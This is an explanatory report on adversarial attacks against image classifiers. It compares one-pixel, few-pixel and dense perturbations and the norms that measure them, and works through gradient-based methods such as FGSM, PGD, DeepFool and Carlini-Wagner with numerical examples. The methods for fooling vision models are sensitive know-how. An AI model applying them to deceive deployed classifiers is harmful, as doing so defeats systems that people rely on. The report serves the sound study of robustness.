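# Adversarial changes to images: one pixel, a few pixels, or slight noise on every pixel

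## What do these attacks change, and how is the size of a change measured?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier output a wrong label. The classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original the perturbation. An attacker can change one pixel, change a few pixels, or shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. The size of a perturbation depends on how it is measured, and one that is tiny on one measure can be as large as possible on another.

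The first of these attacks added noise to the whole image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples. For every network and image they tried, they found a nearly indistinguishable image that the network got wrong, and many of these images also fooled networks trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed how to compute such noise in one step, with a cap on how much any colour value may change. Later, in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) overwrote one randomly chosen pixel with a strong value. This was often enough to fool a network on small images, although some of the values were outside the range that a real image can hold. They went on to an attack that changes more pixels.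 In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) credit them with the idea of changing one pixel, but made that the whole attack and measured systematically how often it works.

### From a picture to a margin

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel of a colour image holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. An ordinary 8-bit file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so every value lies between 0 and 1 and the smallest step the file can record is 1/255, about 0.004. The values are the coordinates of the image as a single point in a space with one dimension per value.

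Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes, such as airplane and cat. Each image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, which most experimenters reduce to 224 by 224 pixels. That gives 50,176 pixels, or 150,528 values. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002% of an ImageNet image, so a one-pixel limit is much tighter on ImageNet. Older work also uses MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels and one value per pixel.

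The network computes one score per class from these values, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns the scores $z_i$ into positive numbers that add up to one, and the number for the highest-scoring class is called the network's confidence. Confidence is a poor guide to whether the label is right. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

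What decides whether an attack has worked is the margin, the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat scores of 3.0 for cat, 2.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog. Softmax converts these scores to confidences of 66%, 30% and 4%, and cat's margin over dog is 0.8. An attacker then alters the picture, and the scores become 2.5, 2.6 and 0.1. The confidences are now 46%, 50% and 4%, the margin is −0.1, and the label is "dog". The images whose margin is exactly zero form the decision boundary, a surface in the space of all images. Every attack described here moves an image from the correct side of that surface to the wrong one, and the attacks differ in which changes they may make to the image.

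### Four sets of allowed changes

The simplest way to define an attack is by the set of images it may produce. Colour values must stay between 0 and 1 in every attack.

- A one-pixel attack changes exactly one pixel, to any colour.
- A few-pixel attack changes at most k pixels, anywhere in the image, each to any colour.
- A cluster attack is a few-pixel attack whose pixels must lie together, in a block, a patch or some other connected group.
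- A dense attack changes nearly every pixel, but moves no colour value by more than a small amount ε.

A row of three mid-grey pixels can be represented as the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the middle of a cube, with one axis per pixel. Changing one pixel moves the point parallel to one edge of the cube, so a one-pixel attack may search three lines that cross at the original point and extend to the cube's walls. With two pixels, the lines become three planes; Su and colleagues draw both cases. If the two pixels must be neighbours, the plane for the left and right pixels drops out, leaving two. A dense attack with ε = 0.1 may search a small solid cube from 0.4 to 0.6 on each axis, which overlaps only slightly with these lines and planes. The point (0.5, 0.5, 1.0) lies on one of the lines but far outside the small cube, while (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) is a corner of the small cube but lies on none of the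 lines or planes.

Real images have the same geometry, with more pieces and more dimensions. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the few-pixel set as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of k pixels. In a colour image, each piece has 3k dimensions. For one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, the set consists of 1,024 three-dimensional boxes, which hold about 17 billion different 8-bit images. For 20 pixels, there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose the locations, without counting the choice of colours. The dense set with ε = 8/255 has one piece, but it can hold up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, all close to the original.

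Changed pixels have far fewer possible locations if they must form a cluster. A 3 by 3 block fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 900 positions, whereas nine free pixels can be arranged in about 3 × 10²¹ ways. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) measures the size of a clustered change as the smallest number of rows, columns, patches or other chosen shapes that covers every changed pixel. Five separate 3 by 3 patches count as five by this measure, and as 45 by the usual count of pixels. The paper gives broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on road signs as physical counterparts of sparse changes.

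### Four ways to measure a change

A norm is a rule that turns a whole perturbation into one number, its size. Write the perturbation as a list of changes $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, one per colour value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). With p = 2, it is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between the two images (ℓ2). As p goes to infinity, it becomes the size of the largest single change (ℓ∞). ℓ0 is the number of changes. It is usually called a norm, although strictly it isn't one, because doubling every change doesn't change the count.

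A colour image of three pixels has nine values. Suppose an attacker raises the red of the first pixel by 0.6, lowers its green by 0.3, raises the blue of the second pixel by 0.2, and leaves the third pixel unchanged. The ℓ1 size of this change is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. The ℓ2 size is the square root of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04, which is 0.7. The ℓ∞ size is the largest single change, 0.6. The table also shows a dense perturbation of the same image, which changes all nine values by 8/255, or about 0.031.

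| Measure | Two pixels repainted | Every value moved by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (ℓ0) | 2 | 3 |
| Colour values changed | 3 | 9 |
| Sum of changes (ℓ1) | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 0.7 | 0.094 |
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | 0.6 | 0.031 |

The dense perturbation is larger by either count but smaller by every other measure, partly because the image is tiny. ℓ1 and ℓ2 grow with the number of values changed, so on a large enough image the same slight noise would also be the larger change by those two measures, while its ℓ∞ size would stay the same.

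The table has two rows for the count because the literature has two conventions. In this report, ℓ0 is the number of changed pixels, and a pixel counts once even if all three of its colours change. Carlini and Wagner and Zhong and Liu use the same rule. In *$\sigma$-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) instead let their attack alter each colour value independently, so it can change 3,072 separate values in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as different kinds of sparsity, element-wise and pixel-wise, with group-wise sparsity as a third. Twenty changed values can sit in as few as seven pixels or as many as twenty, and a budget of twenty pixels allows up to sixty changed values. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared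 few-pixel attacks under a pixel limit, σ-zero was still minimising the number of changed values, which is not quite what the comparison measured.

The ℓ1 size is used mostly as a substitute for the count of changed pixels. The set of few-pixel changes is hard to optimise over because it is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two permitted images can leave the set. For example, if only one pixel may change, the image halfway between one with only its left pixel changed and one with only its right pixel changed has both changed. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the smallest convex set that contains all few-pixel changes. For the mid-grey toy image and two pixels, it consists of every image in the cube whose changes add up to at most 1. By their volume formula, this set fills five sixths of the cube, whereas the three planes of permitted images have no volume. It also contains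 images in which all three pixels change by a third, so an ℓ1 limit encourages sparse changes but cannot guarantee them.

Papers do not always report sizes in the same units. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squared pixel changes by the number of pixels before taking the root, so their 0.058 for one MNIST network corresponds to an ℓ2 size of about 1.6. For CIFAR-10, a few budgets (the largest perturbation an attack may use) have become customary. Zhong and Liu group their models by budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2, 12 in ℓ1 and 20 pixels in ℓ0. None of these norms reliably measures how visible a change is, as Carlini and Wagner conceded.

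### What the attacker knows, wants and achieves

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can compute gradients, which give the rate at which the margin changes with each colour value. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. Black-box attacks differ in which outputs they need. The random one-pixel attack of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan needs only the final label, while their later attack also needs the probability of the correct class.

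An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so it succeeds as soon as the margin is below zero. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder. On CIFAR-10 each image has nine possible targets. If an attacker can push an image into exactly two of them, the untargeted attack counts as a success on that image, while the targeted attack succeeds for two targets out of nine. Carlini and Wagner therefore report targeted results separately for the easiest target, the hardest target and a random one. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan define a stricter untargeted goal, in which the correct class must drop out of the network's top k guesses.

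Two percentages summarise the outcome of an attack. The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the model's answer changes. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack on those 900 changes its answer on 600, the success rate is 67% and the robust accuracy is 30%. If a second model classifies 800 correctly and the attack changes its answer on 500 of them, the robust accuracy is also 30%, but the success rate is 62.5%.

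Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. It is an upper limit, since a better attack might fool the model on more images, and only a mathematical proof can give a lower limit. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that the same model had a robust accuracy at 20 pixels of 75.4% under a white-box attack and 35.2% under a black-box attack that used no gradients. The model had been trained against that white-box attack, and knowing more about a model evidently does not guarantee a stronger attack on it.

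Attacks also differ in the problem they set out to solve. Some look for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0$$

Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted version of this with the ℓ2 size, and Cinà and colleagues pose the untargeted version with a count. Others fix a budget ε in advance and push the margin as low as they can within it:

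$$\min_\delta m(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

A search for the smallest change gives one number per image, and the success rate at any budget can be calculated from those numbers. If five images need 2, 4, 9, 15 and 40 pixels, the success rate is 60% at a budget of 10 and 80% at a budget of 20, and the median is 9. A fixed-budget attack shows only whether it succeeded on each image at one budget, but it can use its whole search on that budget. With either method, a success rate means little unless the budget is stated, because a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

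The last distinction is between standard and robust models. A standard model is trained only on ordinary images, while a robust model is also trained on attacked ones. In this procedure, called adversarial training, developers keep attacking the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the resulting images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST digits, and the error rate under their own dense attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Robust models are usually named after the norm that bounded the attacks in their training. An "ℓ∞-robust" model was trained on dense noise, and its training may not have included any attacks that repaint single pixels.

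## How can one large change and many tiny changes cross the same decision boundary?

An image crosses the decision boundary when its margin falls below zero. A large change to one pixel can lower the margin that far, and slight noise on every pixel can lower it just as much because thousands of tiny effects add up. Which lowers it more depends largely on whether the margin is about equally sensitive to all pixels or far more sensitive to a few.

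### The predicted drop in the margin

The gradient of the margin has one entry for each colour value of the image. If an entry is −0.02, raising that value by 0.1 should lower the margin by about 0.002. Adding up these effects gives the first-order prediction, which treats the margin as a straight line over the whole length of the change:

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_j g_j \delta_j$$

In a dense attack, every $\delta_j$ lies between −ε and ε. The margin falls furthest if the attacker lowers each value that has a positive gradient and raises each value that has a negative one, always by the full ε. Every term then pulls in the same direction, and the predicted drop is ε times the sum of all absolute gradient entries:

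$$\text{drop}_{\text{dense}} = \varepsilon \sum_j |g_j|$$

A few-pixel attacker can push a value all the way to 0 or 1. If the gradient is negative, the value should rise to 1, which leaves room for a change of 1 − x. If it is positive, the value should fall to 0, a change of x. The gain of pixel i is its gradient times this room, summed over the three colour channels c:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c \max\big(-g_{ic}(1-x_{ic}),\; g_{ic}\,x_{ic}\big)$$

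The predicted drop for k pixels is the sum of the k largest gains. In a cluster attack, it is the largest total gain of any permitted group of pixels.

Suppose a pixel has colour values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and gradients −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The attacker gains most by raising red to 1 and lowering green and blue to 0, for a total of 0.024 + 0.010 + 0.009 = 0.043. Dense noise of 8/255 produces a gain of only 0.0019 at the same pixel. Repainting the pixel contributes about 23 times as much, but dense noise also produces gains at the other 1,023 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image.

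The dense formula is one case of a general rule. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves this rule for the training loss, a measure of error that usually rises as the margin falls. An attack with a budget of ε in the ℓp norm raises the loss by ε times the ℓq norm of the loss's gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the attack limits the largest change, the ℓq norm is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If it limits the Euclidean length of the change, the norm is the gradient's Euclidean length, and if it limits the total change, the norm is the largest absolute entry. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same pairing of norms to find the distance from an image to a straight decision boundary. For dense noise, that distance is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

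### One pixel against 3,072 tiny changes

Noise of 8/255 on every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of √3072 × 8/255 = 1.74. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which has a length of √3 = 1.73. By this measure the two changes are almost the same size, but the changes to individual values add up to about 96 for the noise and 3 for the pixel.

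Suppose every entry of the gradient has the same absolute value, a. The noise should then lower the margin by 96a. Each channel of a mid-grey pixel can change by 0.5, so changing all three lowers the margin by 1.5a, and about 64 such pixels match the noise. This figure also holds on average for other colours if positive and negative gradients are equally common, because a value close to one limit can move further towards the other. At best, 32 pixels are enough, if they are black or white and their gradients all point towards the opposite extreme.

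Real gradients are uneven. If one mid-grey pixel has a gradient about 64 times the average, changing that pixel alone has the same effect as the noise. If 20 mid-grey pixels can be changed, their gradients need to average only 3.2 times the overall average. In general, changing a set of mid-grey pixels can match the dense noise if those pixels hold a share of at least 2ε of the total absolute gradient, which is 6.3% when ε is 8/255.

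On ImageNet, experimenters often use a smaller budget of 4/255, but the noise has 49 times as many values to work with.

| | CIFAR-10, noise of 8/255 | ImageNet, noise of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values changed | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Euclidean length of the noise (ℓ2) | 1.74 | 6.1 |
| Total change (ℓ1) | 96 | 2,361 |
| Pixels turned from black to white with the same Euclidean length | 1 | 12 |
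| Mid-grey pixels that match the noise if the gradient is even | 64 | about 1,570 |
| Share of the gradient that the chosen pixels must hold | 6.3% | 3.1% |

The required share is smaller on ImageNet, but a single pixel is also a much smaller part of the image. One pixel would need a gradient about 1,570 times the average to match the noise, and fifty pixels would each need a gradient about 31 times the average.

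However, an attacker only needs to bring the margin below zero, not match the effect of a whole noise budget. Suppose the cat photograph with a margin of 0.8 is a CIFAR-10 image, and noise of 8/255 is just enough to bring it to the boundary. Its absolute gradient entries must then add up to 25.5. If the gradient is even, changing one mid-grey pixel can lower the margin by about 0.0125, so the few-pixel attacker again needs about 64 pixels. Now give a second image the same gradient but a margin of only 0.1. Noise of 1/255 would bring it to the boundary, and so would changing about eight pixels, or one pixel with eight times the average gradient. One-pixel attacks are most plausible on images like this, which are already close to the boundary.

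### How concentrated real gradients are

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the kurtosis of the pixels' gains, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and rises when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. The kurtosis was 11 to 31 on the CIFAR-10 models, 55 on a standard ImageNet model, and 250 to 410 on three convolutional ImageNet models trained against dense noise. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, the best pixel had a predicted gain of 0.46, about 24 times that of most pixels.

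Training against dense noise seems to add to this concentration. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, to first order, such training amounts to penalising the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the quantity a dense attack exploits. Penalties of this kind tend to push many entries to zero and leave a few large ones. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, training of roughly this kind favours classifiers with a small sum of this sort, in the limit of unlimited data, infinite width and vanishingly weak attacks. They also found in measurements of larger networks that adversarial training lowered the sum and made the gradient sparser. These effects work against each other for a few-pixel attacker, who has less gradient to exploit but finds a larger share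 of it in a few places.

### Why random noise does so little

The dense formula assumes that the attacker knows the sign of every gradient entry. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, the effects mostly cancel. The total effect averages zero and typically has a size of ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient, whereas noise chosen using the signs has an effect of ε times the sum of the entries' absolute values. If all entries have the same absolute value, chosen noise is √3072, or about 55, times as effective as random noise on CIFAR-10, and about 388 times as effective on ImageNet. In the cat example, chosen noise removes the whole margin of 0.8, while random noise typically shifts it by 0.014 in either direction.

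The gap between chosen and random noise narrows when the gradient is concentrated in fewer pixels. If one pixel holds the entire gradient, split evenly over its channels, chosen noise is only 1.7 times as effective as random noise. A random change to one pixel also has only three signs to match, one per colour channel, and one in eight of the extreme colours, such as black, white or pure red, matches all three.

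The same square root appears in Euclidean distance. If the boundary is straight, a change in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest change that crosses it, where d is the number of colour values. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved this for linear classifiers, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to boundaries that curve only slightly. Their result requires a very flat boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side must have a radius at least 15,000 times the image's distance to the boundary. Even so, their estimates were close to what they measured on real networks.

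*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) supports this with experiments in which random perturbations changed a label only after many tries, and only when they were much larger than the smallest chosen perturbation of the same image. Training on random noise also protects a network much less than training on chosen noise. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong when trained without noise, 86.2% when trained with random steps of ±ε on every pixel, and 17.9% when trained on chosen noise.

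### Do tiny changes add up to more in larger images?

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by this kind of addition. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size w, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the output raises it by εwn. This total grows with n, while the change to each input stays the same size. They concluded that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. They also argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness, because designers choose components that are easy to train, and these are close to linear.

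The growth is slower than this formula suggests. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noted that designers give networks with more inputs smaller starting weights, in proportion to 1/√n, to keep the signals inside them at a steady size. The effect of the noise then grows with √n, so it is 7 times larger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, rather than the 49 times the formula gives. They proved this for networks before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, though stronger penalties on the gradient weakened it.

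Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised a more basic objection. In a larger image, the tiny changes add up to a larger shift in the score, but the ordinary pixel values also add up to a larger original score. If both grow in proportion, the noise is no more effective than before. They trained one linear classifier to separate handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels, and another at 200 by 200. Fooling each classifier on 99% of the digits took changes with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, about the same change per pixel.

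They also constructed a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weighs all pixels in the right half about equally. An attacker who follows the gradient to the boundary has to turn the right half grey, and a person would no longer assign that image to either class.

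This is a good objection to the claim that linearity and many dimensions are sufficient. The formula for the drop still holds, but the drop matters only relative to the margin. In the black-and-white example, the sum of the gradient entries is large, but so is the margin. The two sets of results on image size also conflict less than they seem to. The digit classifiers learned smooth weights that resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, and these look much the same at either resolution. Tanay and Griffin observed that the perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs consist mostly of fine detail, and additional pixels would give an attacker more of that detail to use.

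### Where the straight-line picture fails

The prediction uses the slope at the starting image, but a repainted pixel travels a long way from there. Lemma 1 of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the resulting error. Let v be the change in pixel i's colour, C the number of colour channels, Δm the true change of the margin, and λᵢ the fastest rate at which the pixel's gradient can change as its colour changes. Then

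$$\Big| \Delta m - \sum_c g_{ic} v_c \Big| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

In the proof, the pixel moves along a straight line from its old colour to its new one. At a fraction t of the way, the gradient has changed by at most λᵢ t‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of the colour change. The slope with respect to t therefore differs from its starting value by at most λᵢ t‖v‖². Integrating this bound from t = 0 to t = 1 gives a total error of at most λᵢ‖v‖²/2, and ‖v‖² is at most C because no channel can change by more than 1.

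For a colour image, the error can reach 1.5λᵢ. If a pixel has a predicted gain of 0.3 and λᵢ is 0.1, the true drop lies between 0.15 and 0.45, so repainting the pixel certainly helps the attacker. If λᵢ is 0.4, the true change could range from a drop of 0.9 to a rise of 0.3. Ranking two pixels is harder, because their order is certain only if their predicted gains differ by more than the sum of their error limits.

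The same proof works for dense noise, with the length of the whole perturbation in place of ‖v‖. On CIFAR-10 that length is the same as for a pixel turned from black to white, so the guaranteed limit on the error is no smaller for dense noise. However, the predicted drop is larger relative to that limit, 32 times as large as for the single pixel if the gradient is spread evenly across the image. Experiments also support the straight-line picture for dense noise. Goodfellow and colleagues traced a digit network's class scores along the chosen direction and found that they rose and fell in nearly straight segments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient size closely predicted the damage from dense attacks.

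The gradient poorly predicts the effect of repainting a whole pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes a test that stops a few-pixel search partway, on images the model still classifies correctly. For every unchanged pixel, the test compares the predicted change in the margin with the actual change after repainting. The correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none, was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, so the prediction explained at most about 8% of the variation. The correlation was between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models, and it was negative on a standard CIFAR-10 model (−0.09) and on two models trained against few-pixel attacks (−0.29 and −0.13). These images had survived part of a search and already contained altered pixels, so the gradient may be a better guide to the first pixel of an untouched image.

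Linear predictions can be least accurate for the pixels with the largest predicted gain. On one robust ImageNet model, the top 0.1% of pixels by predicted gain, about 50 of them, should each have lowered the margin by 0.074, but repainting one raised it by 0.020 on average. These pixels accounted for between 5% and 8% of the total predicted gain, so if the linear prediction had held, they would have lowered the margin more than dense noise of 4/255. On two robust CIFAR-10 models, repainting the top pixel did lower the margin, but by only about a fifth or a sixth of the predicted amount.

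Other uses of the gradient were more reliable. Setting each channel to the extreme indicated by the gradient's sign gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On robust ImageNet models, the gradient was also much better at ranking the contributions of pixels already changed than at ranking new pixels. The summed effects of adding one pixel and restoring another had correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of doing both. The gradient's errors therefore seem to come less from interactions between pixels than from the margin changing nonlinearly when a single pixel changes by a large amount.

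Few-pixel attacks that rely on a single gradient step have the same weakness. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network against such an attack. A stronger set of attacks then made the network misclassify every test image by changing at most 20 pixels. The one-step attack's main problem was its choice of pixels, since the stronger attacks mostly changed different ones. The size of its changes mattered less. The network classified 90% of the images correctly when the one-step attack was at full strength, and still at least 69% when the researchers scaled the changes down to various strengths.

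### Is accumulation necessary?

Su and colleagues used their one-pixel results to question the accumulation argument. They wrote that if changing one pixel is enough to alter the classification of a considerable number of images, the accumulation of many small changes "might not be necessary" to explain why images are sensitive to small perturbations.

One-pixel attacks show that adversarial examples don't always need many small changes. This doesn't contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who were explaining how changes too small to matter individually can matter together, and who called such accumulation sufficient, not necessary. The one-pixel change is also small only in the number of pixels it alters. On three CIFAR-10 networks, it altered each channel of the pixel by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255, about as much as repainting a mid-grey pixel black or white. That gives a Euclidean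 length of roughly 0.84 to 0.98, about half that of noise that changes every channel of every pixel by 8/255.

The two positions differ more over linearity. Under a linear model, changing one pixel can cross the decision boundary if the image has a small margin or that pixel has an unusually large gradient. The measurements on whole-pixel changes suggest that the margin's curvature often matters too, which a linear explanation leaves out. The accumulation argument therefore explains dense attacks well but doesn't fully explain adversarial examples in general.

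Many images are vulnerable to both kinds of change, or at least to changes between the two extremes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) fixed the total change and then limited how much of it could go into any one colour value. The total for CIFAR-10 was 4, slightly more than it takes to turn one pixel from black to white. With only the total fixed, the best attack, to first order, changes the values with the largest gradients until each reaches 0 or 1. A cap of 32/255 per value forces an attack to spread the full total over at least 32 values, and a cap of 2/255 over at least 510.

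Across 18 combinations of attack, standard model and dataset, attacks that capped the change to each value at 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of their original success, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. The cap had to apply while the perturbation was being computed. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped finished perturbations to the same limit, success was up to 88 percentage points lower, because the attack could no longer compensate for the lost change elsewhere.

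These figures count successful attacks but don't measure how much the cap reduced the drop in the margin, so an attack weakened by the cap could still score well if it had been stronger than necessary. In one ImageNet case, success rose from 63.5% to 67.3% under a cap. Since the cap only removes options, the original search must have missed some successful perturbations that were available to it. The effect of a cap varied more from case to case on adversarially trained models, which would fit with Lunk and colleagues' finding that such training concentrates the gradient in fewer values.

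## How does slight noise on every pixel fool a classifier, and how little is enough?

A dense attack works because thousands of small shifts, each of which lowers the margin, add up. The methods below differ in how they find those shifts, and in whether they keep the change within a fixed limit or search for the smallest change that alters the label.

| Method | What it looks for | What the attacker needs |
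|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | A wrong answer within a fixed budget | One gradient |
| Projected gradient descent | A wrong answer within a fixed budget | One gradient per step |
| DeepFool | The smallest change, usually in ℓ2 | Gradients for several classes per step |
| Carlini-Wagner | The smallest change | Thousands of gradients |
| AutoAttack | A wrong answer within a fixed budget | Gradients and class scores |
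| Square Attack | A wrong answer within a fixed budget | Class scores only |
| Universal perturbation | One pattern within a fixed budget for many images | Gradients on other images |

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient once and then move every colour value by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

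Here J is the training loss for the correct label y. With two classes, raising the loss is the same as lowering the margin, but with more classes, the two goals can require opposite changes to some pixel values.

Suppose a linear classifier takes three grey pixels as input, all at 0.5. The margin is 0.28 and its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the method lowers the first and third pixels to 0.4 and raises the second to 0.6. The margin falls by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, to −0.07, and the label changes. A budget of 0.08 would have brought the image exactly to the boundary, but the method does not search for that point. Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

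Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and adversarial noise with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Their best-known example uses a deep network, GoogLeNet, and a photograph of a panda. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces this example, in which the network's classification changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%. The budget was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file after GoogLeNet rescales the pixel values.

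### Many steps: projected gradient descent

On a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a direction that was right at the start can be wrong at the end of a full-size step. Projected gradient descent takes a smaller step, recomputes the gradient, and brings the perturbation back inside the budget whenever it leaves. Zhong and Liu write the update as

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha \, s(\nabla_\delta J)\big)$$

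where α is the step size, s turns the gradient into a direction, and Π is the return to the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, s takes the sign of each entry and Π clips each change to between −ε and ε. For an ℓ2 budget, s scales the gradient to length 1 and Π shrinks a perturbation that has become too long. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. If it starts from the original image and takes a single step of size ε, it is the fast gradient sign method again.

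A two-pixel example shows what the extra steps buy. Let the margin be 0.09 + 0.8δ₁ − 0.2δ₂ − 5δ₁δ₂, with a budget of 0.1. The signs at the start tell the attacker to lower the first pixel and raise the second. One full step does so and leaves the margin at 0.04, so the attack fails. Steps of 0.05 succeed:

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Margin | Slope for pixel 1 | Slope for pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
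| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0525 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.10 (clipped from −0.15) | −0.05 | −0.005 | | |

Lowering the first pixel's value reverses the slope for the second. The repeated attack recalculates the slope after its first step and then changes the second pixel in the opposite direction, but the one-step attack has already made the largest change allowed.

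### Searching for the nearest point on the boundary

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, treats the boundary as flat, an assumption that *TabAttackBench* (2025) sets out for the two-class case. The nearest point on a flat boundary lies straight along the gradient g, at

$$\delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|g\|_2^2}\, g$$

In the three-pixel example this gives changes of −0.107, 0.053 and −0.027, with a Euclidean length of 0.122. The smallest successful sign step changes every pixel by 0.08 and has a length of 0.139. DeepFool's change is shorter, but its largest change to a single pixel is bigger, so which point is nearest depends on the norm. Because real boundaries curve, DeepFool repeats the calculation from each new point until the label changes. With many classes, each step moves toward the class whose boundary, treated as flat, is nearest.

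Carlini and Wagner turned the search into a single quantity to minimise:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L(x+\delta)$$

The penalty L is positive while the answer is still correct and drops to zero once the attack has succeeded. Whether the attack succeeds depends on c. Suppose L equals the margin when the margin is positive and zero otherwise. In the three-pixel example, c = 0.05 is too weak because the minimum lies at a margin of 0.15, where the image still has its correct label. Any c above 0.107 puts the minimum on the boundary, at the same point DeepFool found. On a real network, nobody knows the right c in advance, so the attack runs several times with different values, and common implementations allow 10,000 steps.

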